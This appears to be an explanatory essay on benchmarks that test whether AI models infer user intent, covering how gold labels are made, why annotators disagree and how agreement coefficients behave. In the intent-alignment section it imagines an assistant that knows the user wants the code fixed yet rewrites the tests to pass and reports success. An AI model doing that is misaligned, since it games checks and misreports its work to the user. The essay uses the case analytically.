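# Evaluating a model's grasp of user intent when people disagree about what the user meant

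## What an intent benchmark measures and whose judgement its labels record

An intent benchmark tests how well an AI model works out what a person believes or wants from what that person wrote or said. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and their users tend to leave a good deal out of their instructions. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 logged sessions between users and coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs). In 56% of them, the opening instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent then has to infer the missing requirements or ask about them.

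An intent benchmark scores a model's inference about what the user meant by comparing it with a right answer, which people usually supply. Those people often disagree with one another, and most of them are not the user.

### The parts of a benchmark

The basic unit is the item: one message or conversation, with a question about the user's beliefs or goals. Take an invented one. A developer tells a coding assistant, "Make the login tests pass before the demo." (The tests are small programs that check whether the login code behaves as it should.) The question is what the user wants the assistant to do, and there are three options:

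- A: repair the login code.
- B: update the tests, which are out of date.
- C: switch off the failing tests for now.

Ten annotators, the people who label items, read the message. Six choose A, three choose B and one chooses C, which gives vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The benchmark's builders need a gold label, the single answer that counts as correct. If they use the most popular answer, the gold label is A. A model then scores 1 on this item for answering A and 0 for answering B or C, and the published result is its average score over all the items.

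Real benchmarks follow this plan with some variations. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) merges 49 existing datasets from 12 domains into one multiple-choice test. Each item has a context, a question, up to ten options and one or more correct answers. The correct answers come from the source datasets, and the wrong options are a random draw from the other intents in the same dataset. If the draw had left out option B for the login item, no option would have matched three annotators' reading, and the item would have looked easier than it is.

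Because some items have several correct answers, Yin and colleagues score each with F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the model's choices that are correct) with recall (the fraction of the correct answers that the model chose):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that picks one of two correct answers and nothing else has precision 1 and recall 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. When there is only one correct answer and the model picks one answer, F1 is either 1 or 0.

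All 20 models in the study scored below 60% on the full test of 12,909 items, against an estimated human score of 81.1%. On a harder subset of 470 items, 17 of the 20 scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. This is partly because Yin and colleagues chose the subset from items that every open model had failed. But GPT-5.4, which was not used in the selection, also scored below chance, at 11.7%. A score below chance suggests that models favour a particular answer other than the gold one. They may share a misreading, or some of the gold labels may be wrong or debatable, since choosing items that all models fail brings in bad labels along with hard questions. The human score can't show which explanation is right, because Yin and colleagues estimated it from human scores and annotator agreement reported for the source datasets, and no people were tested on the 470 items.

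People's answers can differ from a benchmark's gold labels. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine social and commonsense reasoning benchmarks that give each item one gold label, and had 117 people answer them. The participants' answers matched the gold label 69.7% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time on a task about recognising supportive remarks, where random guessing would give 50%. One remark in that task was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its gold label is "unsupportive", but participants rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

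### Belief, goal and intent

Much of the vocabulary comes from psychological research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. *ToMBench* (2024), a test of that ability in language models, takes its definitions from a catalogue that psychologists drew up for studies of young children. A belief is something a person thinks is true, and it can differ from reality or from what the observer believes. Desires are wants and preferences. Intentions concern what people do to pursue their goals. The classic belief items involve a mistaken belief. For example, *CogToM* (2026) includes stories in which someone has not seen an object being moved, and the model must say where that person thinks it is.

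*OmniToM* (2026) records each belief as one minimal proposition, along with who holds it, whether it is true, false or unknown, and several other labels, such as who else has access to it. For the login message, an entry might list the user as the holder, "the login code is broken" as the belief, and "unknown" as the status.

"Intent" is the loosest of these words. Yin and colleagues define it as a cognitive state related to goals and plans, and their items range from booking a flight to citing a paper. Here, a goal is the state of affairs the user wants, and the intent behind a message is what the user wants done to get there. Annotators of the login item may attribute the same goal to the user, a login page that works at the demo, and choose different intents only because they disagree about what the user believes. One who picks A probably assumes the user thinks the code is broken, while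 one who picks B assumes the user thinks the code is fine and the tests are stale.

### Inferring what a user wants and acting on it

Intent matters for AI alignment as well as for convenience. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In an interview with Filan (2021), he called this property intent alignment. Under this definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is wrong about the person's tastes but still aligned, because it was trying to satisfy them.

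A benchmark that only tests whether a model can identify what the user wants measures an ability, whereas intent alignment concerns the model's motive. A model can have either without the other. Suppose the login user wanted the code repaired. One assistant misreads the message as B, rewrites the tests to accept whatever the code now does, and reports success. Another understands that the user wants a repair but finds it difficult, and rewrites the tests because that is quicker. The user gets the same files from both. Only the second has failed at intent alignment, and an evaluator can't tell them apart without knowing what the user wanted and what each assistant thought the user wanted.

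Some benchmarks grade what a model does instead of asking it what the user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents unclear instructions for running software systems and scores whether they acted safely, acted on the wrong target or went further than the instruction allowed. It counts asking for clarification separately from refusing. This distinction is useful because, on Christiano's account, an aligned assistant also tries to judge when a question is worth the interruption.

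Liu and colleagues also grade finished work. The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received a partial instruction instead of the full specification. That drop alone could reflect poor inference or poor follow-through. Liu and colleagues examined the failed runs and attributed most of them to how agents used evidence. Some agents never opened the record that would have settled the question, and others fixed the one case the user had reported but missed the rule behind it. These findings point to poor inference, though they provide little evidence about motive.

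Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, and he thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to define than "trying". Anyone who builds an intent benchmark still has to decide what the phrase means for each item and record that decision as a label.

### Three things a label may stand for

Label A on the login item might be a claim about what the user had in mind, what observers take the user to mean, or what the text gives good reason to conclude. Papers seldom specify which. The three often coincide, but they can differ.

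What the user had in mind is close to what the philosopher Paul Grice called speaker-meaning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains his view, a speaker means something by intending to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. With a request, the effect is an action. The login user therefore meant whichever of A, B or C they intended the assistant to carry out on reading the message. (They may have meant none of them. A person in a hurry can want the tests to pass without having thought about how.)

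The user is the obvious person to ask what they meant. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) states that people have privileged access to their own mental states, which everyone else must infer from behaviour and expression. In *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-party labels, which come from the person whose state is in question, from third-party labels, which come from someone else who sees only the text or its context. They studied emotion, and had 123 social media users label the feelings in their own posts. An intent benchmark could likewise have users label their own intent, but most use text whose writers can no longer be reached.

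Third-party labels most directly record what observers would take the user to mean. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), for example, annotators saw only the prompt, wrote a sentence stating the user's underlying intent, and judged whether the prompt was harmful. Although the annotators were asked what the user intended, their answers are outsiders' interpretations, and other outsiders can interpret the same prompt differently. When reduced to safe or harmful, the new labels matched the prompts' existing labels from an older safety dataset only 72% of the time.

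Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, addressed a similar problem with emotion by separating the writer's feelings, the reader's feelings and the emotion in the text itself. In their example, a journalist may feel calm when writing the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final", while a French reader may react strongly to it. The parallel with intent is imperfect because a "reader" label records the reader's own reaction, whereas an annotator of intent judges what someone else meant. Still, their "writer" labels came from annotators who judged existing texts from the writer's point of view, and labels collected this way are third-party, not first-party.

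If the standard is what the text gives good reason to conclude, a majority of observers can fail to meet it. Philosophers of art have a worked-out version of this standard, called hypothetical intentionalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, it holds that a work's meaning is the best guess a suitably informed audience would make about the author's intention from public evidence. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* appears to recommend that the Irish poor sell their children as food, but an audience that knows the background concludes that it is satire. Actual readers can fall short of that informed audience, as many of the first readers of Daniel Defoe's *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* did when they took an ironic attack at face value.

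The standard objection to hypothetical intentionalism is that if the author's diary turned up and refuted the best conjecture about what the author meant, there would be no reason to keep the conjecture. Defenders reply that the diary settles what the author meant, while the conjecture still settles what the utterance meant. That answer may be acceptable for literature, but it is much harder to accept for an assistant that is supposed to do what its user wants, since the user can come back and say, "That isn't what I asked for." Hypothetical intentionalism is at least fair as a standard for grading models, because no model should lose marks for missing something that nothing in its evidence revealed.

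The login message can have three different answers. Suppose the user mentioned in passing, earlier in the conversation, that the login page had been deliberately redesigned, and the failing tests all look for a button the redesign removed. Six of ten annotators miss this detail and choose A. A careful reader who connects the two facts has good reason to choose B. But the user has a demo in twenty minutes and just wants the failures off the screen, so the true answer is C. A benchmark's designers could defend any of the three as the gold label, and the same model answer would be correct under one labelling policy and wrong under the other two.

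Some benchmarks avoid disagreement about what the user meant by deciding the intent in advance. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) gives a coding agent a vague request for a website and keeps a detailed specification hidden for grading. *ClarEval* (2026) starts from clear programming problems, makes them ambiguous, and stores the original intent in a table from which a simulated user answers the agent's questions. Nobody can dispute the label, because there is no real user to contradict it. But a reader may not be able to recover that intent from the vague request alone, so it makes sense for these tests to give the agent more information, as feedback or as answers to its questions.

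*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) instead uses a language model to extract the intents from each query as gold labels. It supports these labels with agreement scores measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who did the same task scored 0.87 with each other, and the model scored 0.83 and 0.81 with them. This is good evidence of reliability, the extent to which annotators agree with one another or with themselves on a second pass. Validity, the extent to which labels match the user's actual belief or goal, is a separate property, because both people and the model could misread a query in the same way and still agree.

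Even a first-party label that records exactly what the user meant can omit something the work requires. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for "a retry module to pay again". The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them literally would charge customers twice. The user would not want that, but they weren't thinking about double charges when they wrote the request, so asking them what they meant would not have revealed the problem.

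### Four ways of handling disagreement

A benchmark's builders may want to measure any of these targets, but their data for the login item is ten votes, split six, three and one. An item on which careful annotators still disagree is called a contested item. Researchers deal with contested items in four main ways. Agreement statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, measure how far annotators agree across a whole set of items, usually correcting for chance. Majority-vote gold labels treat the leading answer, here A, as the only correct one. Soft labels keep the whole distribution, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and compare the model's answer with it. Learning from disagreement trains a model on individual annotators' answers, so that it can predict how people will divide over an item or how a particular annotator would label it.

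## Why people disagree about what a user believes or wants

If six annotators choose A, three choose B and one chooses C, the count alone doesn't explain why they disagreed. Someone may have clicked the wrong option, or the annotators may have understood the question differently. The user's message may lack a fact that would have settled the matter. The annotators may also have read the message equally carefully and still interpreted it differently, or the user may not have made up their mind. The right remedy depends on the cause. A benchmark's builders should correct misclicks and reword confusing questions, but if they remove a real difference in interpretation, they lose information about how people understand the message.

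*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Whether different labels for a user's intent can all be right depends on what the labels describe. If A and B describe what the login user had in mind, at most one can be right unless the user wanted both, but both can be right if they describe what a sensible reader could take the message to mean.

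### Annotator error

The annotator who chose C may have been skimming and hit the wrong button. One way to find out is to show annotators their own labels later and ask whether they still stand by them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and explanation for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still endorsed their own explanation.

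In one item, annotators judged whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given a text stating that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. On the second check, that annotator rejected the explanation, but two colleagues accepted it. All four accepted the reading that the text gives only the low end of the range and so leaves the maximum open.

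On rereading, annotators no longer endorsed 221 of their 1,933 explanations. That left 129 of the 878 distinct labels without an endorsed explanation, and removing those labels reduced the average number per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors were common, but a good deal of variation remained without them. These rates apply only to contested items, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew all 500 from a pool on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The check may also have counted some changes of mind as errors, because annotators reread their own labels alongside everyone else's explanations and could have been persuaded by a colleague.

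The lone vote for C may be an error or a valid reading. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels from fewest votes to most, 42 of the first 100 were errors, against about 15 expected from a random ranking. A label with few votes is therefore worth checking, but more than half of those 100 were not errors. If the annotator who chose C explains a month later that "before the demo" suggests there is no time for anything else, the vote should stand.

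### Missing context

Annotators can't tell from the login message whether people can currently log in. An annotator who knew that the login page works when used by hand would probably choose B, and one who knew that it rejects every password would choose A. Without that fact, each annotator has to guess, and ten careful people can guess differently.

An evaluator can test this by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the votes converge. They could tell one fresh group that the page works and another that it is broken. If the first group settles on B and the second on A, the original split came mostly from the missing fact. If three people in ten still choose B after hearing that the page is broken, something else is also contributing to the disagreement.

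Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested whether people agree more in their judgements of model responses when they know the context of the query. They first used a language model to sort 3,580 queries from five evaluation datasets. It classified about 18% as lacking essential information and fewer than 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having two distinct meanings. For the queries that needed more context, they generated follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. People then compared pairs of responses with or without this context. Agreement among them was about 3 to 5 percentage points higher when they had the context.

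The gain is modest, and the added context may not explain all of it. People who received the context also had to check each response against each added requirement before giving an overall preference, and that step could by itself make their judgements more alike. On the other hand, they were judging which response was better, and tastes can differ however much people know about the user. A missing fact could matter more for a question like the login one, where a single detail rules out most of the options.

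### An unclear question or label scheme

One annotator may read "What does the user want the assistant to do?" as a question about the next action, and another as a question about the result the user hopes for. The answer options can also overlap. Repairing the login code might involve changing a test, so an annotator who expects that could reasonably choose A or B. Ying and colleagues distinguish items whose evidence leaves the answer open from items where people interpret the task differently. Both kinds produce a spread of votes, but only in the first kind is the disagreement about the user. A form that accepts only one answer can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't.

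Written explanations are the most direct way to detect this problem. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators explained each label as they gave it. Their labels often differed because they were judging the truth of different parts of the content. The explanations also showed that in about 13% of cases, annotators who gave the same label had understood the text differently, which can't be seen in vote counts. Among the six votes for A, for instance, some annotators may think the user cares about the login page, while others may think the user cares about the tests and sees repairing the code as the honest way to get them passing.

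*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared pairs of annotators on two datasets of this kind. Two annotators whose explanations fell into the same category of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how people read the item, before they choose a label. This evidence comes from natural language inference, and no comparable study has sorted explanations of what a user wanted. Having language models write the explanations to save money would also be risky. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, found that a mixture of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but the models made idiosyncratic judgements and their explanations varied much less in style.

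Repeat labelling can also expose a weak label scheme. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, assigned each segment one of seven causal functions, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. The functions came in much the same order, but shifted by one step. It is hard to generalise from one reader, but the pattern looks more like unclear boundaries between categories than a new understanding of the stories. Similarly, an annotator of the login item could be certain both times that the tests are out of date, and hesitate only over whether the user wants them rewritten or switched off.

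### Real differences between annotators

An engineer who has spent years maintaining an unreliable test suite will suspect the tests first, while someone who has watched a login page fail in front of customers will suspect the code. Even if both get the same message and a clear question, the engineer may choose B and the other person A, and each may make the same choice again next month.

A lasting difference between annotators is steadier than a passing error, and repeat labelling can measure that steadiness. Interpreting the results requires knowing how consistent a person normally is. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a small check in which annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again. On each of three questions, between 16 and 19 of the 24 repeated ratings were identical to the originals,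 and none moved by more than one point. If people don't fully reproduce their own answers, some of the disagreement between two people comes from the same inconsistency.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical model that separates these sources. In its simpler form, it treats the tendency of annotator i to give item j the correct label on occasion t as a sum:

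Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ(j) is the item's true label, which everyone is trying to report, and β(j) is how hard the item is for anybody. The term ρ(i) is the annotator's standing habit across items, such as always suspecting the tests, and σ(i, j, t) is the effect of the occasion, such as tiredness. The fuller form lets the truth itself vary from person to person:

μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j)

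The new term δ(i, j) represents annotator i's own settled reading of item j. If it is zero for everyone, there is one answer that all the annotators are trying to give, and they disagree because some make mistakes. If it is large, they disagree because they interpret the item differently.

Chew and colleagues fitted models of this sort to data collected by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, using two definitions of error. The odds that an annotator would depart from the consensus label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that annotators would later reject their own label were about a third lower. People who broke with the majority on an ambiguous item mostly stood by their label when they reconsidered it, as we would expect if the readings really differ. However, Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the annotation patterns, so the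 first result is partly circular.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the dataset fits individual truths better than a single shared one. This seems too strong. The dataset has only four annotators, and one who was unusually reluctant to retract anything could account for much of the difference between them. In the model of who accepted whose explanations, items varied nearly as much as judges did (standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.08 on the model's scale). The paper also concedes that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Annotators do differ in stable ways, but that doesn't make their readings equally good. The engineer's suspicion of tests, for example, might be based on experience or might just be a bad habit.

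### A user whose mind is not settled

So far we have assumed that the user has a definite belief and wish, and that the difficulty is finding out what they are. There are philosophical and psychological reasons to doubt that this is always true.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that whether someone believes something does not always have a yes-or-no answer. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, such as to say it, act on it, and feel surprised if it turns out false, and a person can have only some of them. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname may fail to recall it one day, recall it the next, and be able to pick it from a list on both days. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of this, there need be no further fact about whether the person really has the belief. This differs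 from ordinary uncertainty because a person can be steadily 60% sure of something, whereas an in-between believer acts like a believer in some situations and not in others.

The login user might be in this position. If a colleague asked, they would say that the code is fine and the tests are stale. But they would try the login page before letting a customer use it, and they would be only mildly surprised if it failed. Part of the evidence therefore supports an annotator who assumes the user thinks the code works, and part supports one who assumes the user thinks it doesn't.

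Psychologists have raised a similar doubt about wants. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one, so their apparent preference depended on how the experimenters asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concludes that people often form a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already had. The login user may say yes to "Shall I update the old tests?" and no to "Is it all right if nothing checks the login button any more?", even though both questions may describe the same change.

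Many goals, though, are definite even when the user hasn't stated them. The login user wants the page to work at the demo and doesn't want the assistant to delete the customer database, and had both wishes before anyone asked. The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson (2008) similarly argued that some preferences exist before anyone elicits them, and that people discover them when they meet the right option. The betting experiments used pairs of roughly equal value, where a slight influence from the wording can change the answer. Few people would reverse their choice between a working login page and a broken one. Malaviya and colleagues allow for both kinds of user, noting that people leave queries vague either to save time or because they are unsure what they need.

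The reply is right about a large share of everyday requests, but mostly about what the user wants to achieve. Users are more often undecided about how to achieve it. For example, a user can be clear about wanting a successful demo and have no view about whether to edit the code or the tests. Even when a user is undecided, some labels can be plainly false, because a user who can't choose between A and B may still be sure that they don't want C.

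None of the tests on annotators can detect that a user hasn't decided what they want. Giving annotators more context about the project won't help, and annotators who all stand by their labels may all be wrong to have picked a specific intent. The evaluator has to ask the user more than once, with different wording and some time between questions. Consistent answers suggest that the user already had a preference, though the first question may have created it. If the answers change with the wording, the accurate label is "undecided", which a benchmark that offers only A, B and C can't record.

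### How common disagreement is

Estimates vary widely, mainly with the kind of item. In a study by Ying and colleagues with 2,685 trials, or about ten per item, answers matched the published labels 69.7% of the time on average, but the rate differed widely between tasks. It was 88% for simple ethical questions, 82% for questions about characters' beliefs and actions, 73% for irony, 68% for everyday social situations (the Social IQA benchmark), 53% for a set of deliberately ambiguous stories, and 45% for supportive remarks. The 45% is probably less poor than it looks. Ying and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 50%, but they sorted those answers into three bands (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so blind guessing would score about 33%.

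These percentages measure how often participants matched the benchmark's label, so they don't show how much participants disagreed with one another. If all ten participants gave the same answer and the published label was different, the item would score zero. Participants split over whether the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" was ironic, while on a question about a self-driving car with failed brakes, they were unsure. Ying and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating with every answer. On some irony items, answers clustered at both ends of the scale with high confidence, which suggests that participants interpreted the items differently rather than being unsure.

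Agreement was lower still in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026). The study took 200 utterances from each of four widely used conversation datasets, had four new annotators choose one emotion for each utterance, and counted the original label as a fifth vote. At least four of the five votes matched for only 35% of utterances, and most of those were labelled neutral. Chance-corrected agreement was also low, between 0.14 and 0.43. The sample was designed to include every emotion in each dataset, so it probably contains more of the rare, difficult emotions than ordinary conversation does and may overstate how much people usually disagree.

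Ben Khalifa and colleagues studied feelings, but they also coded some of the utterances for possible sources of disagreement, including unclear intent. When two or three of the five votes agreed, the speaker's intent was usually unclear, and more utterances had several competing intents than had one. Unclear context was also common. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the pattern reversed for utterances on which all five votes differed.

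The best evidence that people often agree comes from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which tests Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability to each. Three of the paper's authors rechecked 249 questions about characters' mental states from existing benchmarks. On 219 questions, at least two of them chose the same single answer, and that answer always matched the benchmark's. All three agreed on 211.

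How the 249 questions were selected explains much of this. They came from questions that Jev had already answered correctly, which favours easy ones with sound labels. Chung and colleagues then had a language model write reasons for every option and told it to flag a question as unusable if the story could not reasonably support the benchmark's answer. This screening and a later review cut the set from 531 questions to 249. Two of the three votes could also reflect a change of mind after reading those reasons. Even so, 30 questions, or 12%, had no majority answer.

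In the same study, Chung and colleagues drew another sample without looking at any model's answers, which gives a fairer figure. On the 270 questions that all three people answered, any two of them agreed 82% of the time on average. That is far higher than the agreement in the emotion datasets, probably in large part because of the kind of items used. The writer of a story about a moved object decides who saw it move and can put the answer in the text, whereas the login user was only trying to get ready for a demo, not to make their beliefs clear to a reader.

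## What agreement statistics show and what they leave out

Benchmark builders usually report disagreement as one number for the whole dataset. The simplest such number is percentage agreement, the fraction of items on which two annotators gave the same label. With more annotators, it is the fraction of label pairs on the same item that match. The ten labels on the login item form 45 pairs. The six A labels form 15 matching pairs and the three B labels form 3, so agreement on that item is 18/45, or 0.40.

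Percentage agreement is easy to inflate. If almost every item in a dataset deserves the same label, two people can agree most of the time by giving that label without reading the items. Researchers therefore tend to also report one of several chance-corrected coefficients.

### The coefficients

The common ones all share one form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

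A negative result means that annotators agreed less often than chance would predict. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two annotators who both label every item. If p1(k) and p2(k) are the fractions of items to which each annotator gave label k, and Σ means adding up over all the labels, then

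chance agreement = Σ p1(k) × p2(k)

Fleiss' kappa (1971) is for any fixed number of annotators per item, m, who need not be the same people each time. If n(i, k) of them gave item i the label k, the agreement on that item is

P(i) = Σ n(i, k) × (n(i, k) − 1) / (m × (m − 1))

This is the same quantity that was 0.40 for the login item. Observed agreement is the average of P(i) over all items. Chance agreement is Σ p(k)², where p(k) is the fraction of all labels in the dataset that are k.

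Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

D(observed) is how much a label differs, on average, from the other labels on the same item. D(expected) is the average difference between any two labels in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. Items can have different numbers of labels, but the calculation excludes any item with only one. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two labels. For unordered labels such as A, B and C, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical ratings, it can be the squared distance, so that 4 versus 5 counts much less than 1 versus 5.

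The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 on the assumption that annotators guess only on hard items. Two people who guess among q labels will match 1/q of the time. Gwet estimates how often they guess from how evenly the labels are spread, taking Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k)) as a fraction of its largest possible value, 1 − 1/q. Multiplying the two gives

chance agreement = Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k)) / (q − 1)

When one label dominates, this is small, while the chance agreement in kappa is large.

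| Coefficient | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | two or more | skips incomplete pairs | no credit for near misses |
| Cohen's kappa | the same two throughout | needs both labels on every item | weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | a fixed number per item | not in the standard form | no credit for near misses |
| Krippendorff's alpha | any number | allowed | built in |
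| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | allowed in the general form | weighted version, AC2 |

The chance-corrected coefficients, in their usual form, also require one label per item from each annotator. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three annotators mark up to three emotions in each of 1,677 sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They computed alpha separately for each of eight emotions and got values from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. They take these values as a sign that such coefficients don't suit the task. For one sentence, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main slot empty and wrote in "pessimism". The two readings are close, but none of the eight alphas can reflect that. The same problem would arise in a benchmark that lets annotators tick several goals for one user.

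Missing labels can distort agreement scores even more. Ohman and Koufakou also measured agreement with F1, treating one annotator's labels as the answers and another's as predictions. One of the three annotators gave an emotion to only 184 sentences. That annotator's average F1 with the other two was 0.08 when blanks counted as "no emotion", and 0.39 on the 184 sentences alone. Not all of the rise comes from handling the blanks properly, because the other two annotators also agreed more on those sentences (0.49, against 0.38 overall).

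### Eight disagreements in a hundred messages

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 messages to a chatbot has malicious intent. Both say no to 90 messages and yes to 2. They disagree on the other 8, and each annotator says yes to 4 of those. Percentage agreement is 92%.

Each annotator said yes 6 times and no 94 times. For Cohen's kappa:

chance agreement = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887

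kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

For AC1, with two labels:

chance agreement = 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both 0.29 as well. The gap between 0.29 and AC1's 0.91 comes entirely from what each formula assumes about chance agreement. Kappa assumes that two people who each say no 94% of the time would agree on 89% of messages by chance. That leaves 11 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the annotators achieved only 3 of them. AC1 treats the high share of noes as evidence that most messages were easy and involved little guessing, so it makes only a small correction for chance.

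A benchmark author who saw only the 0.92 or the 0.91 would probably publish the labels, while one who saw only the 0.29 would conclude that the annotators barely agree on what counts as malicious intent, and would rewrite the guidelines or look for new annotators.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. Critics object that the make-up of the dataset can lower annotators' kappa. If the same two people had still disagreed on 8 items but agreed on 46 yeses and 46 noes, kappa would be 0.84.

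AC1 has a worse problem here, though. If two annotators each flagged 6 of the 100 messages at random, without reading any, they would agree on about 89, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.87. An AC1 of 0.91 is therefore hardly better than guessing. For a benchmark meant to test whether a model can find malicious messages, the low kappa is the more useful warning.

Reporting agreement for each label is even more informative. Of the 10 messages that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged 2. The F1 between the annotators is 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 8) = 0.33 for yes and 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 8) = 0.96 for no. The annotators agree very well about which messages are harmless but poorly about which are malicious, a difference that neither 0.29 nor 0.91 shows.

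Real intent labels show the same dependence on how the labels are spread. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorts users' messages into twelve health intents and compares a model's labels with a person's. Agreement was 82% and kappa 0.78, so the correction made little difference, because with that many labels in use, chance agreement was only 0.17. (The sample included only messages whose label matched the intent of the whole conversation, which probably left out some hard ones.)

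In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people labeled 300 chatbot conversations by whether the user's task was completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62% of labels, with a kappa of 0.25. One of them agreed with the model's labels only 52% of the time, but with a higher kappa of 0.29. The two pairs therefore rank in opposite orders on percentage agreement and kappa.

The sample matters as much as the coefficient. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels so that rare failures would be well represented. On that sample, one person agreed with the model 52% of the time and the other 39%. Reweighting to the natural mix of conversations raised the estimates to 72% and 81%, respectively, which reversed the order of the two people.

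### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word, usually taken from a scale that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch needed labels for a worked example about neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". They didn't base them on any study of how much disagreement a later analysis can tolerate.

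Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, set a stricter standard in his 1980 textbook on content analysis. He advised relying on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. This standard does address how researchers can use the data, but it also began as a working rule for one project, a study of television violence. Krippendorff thought the cutoff should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

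Researchers now use these words and cutoffs to make practical decisions, such as which labels to analyse. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses a language model to code chatbot replies and keeps only the fields on which the model and a human coder reached a kappa above 0.60. The cutoff excluded the fields for what kind of person or service a reply recommended (0.54) and whether the reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (0.28). Excluding labels that two coders can't reproduce is reasonable, but it also tends to remove the questions that require the most interpretation, as questions about what a user wants often do.

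In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people judged whether users' messages to a model were collaborative or directive. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.506, which the paper calls moderate. The paper describes a classifier's agreement with their majority label as fair. On Landis and Koch's scale, that agreement was slight on one of the three tasks (0.199) and fair on another (0.217), but the difference between these two values is too small to matter.

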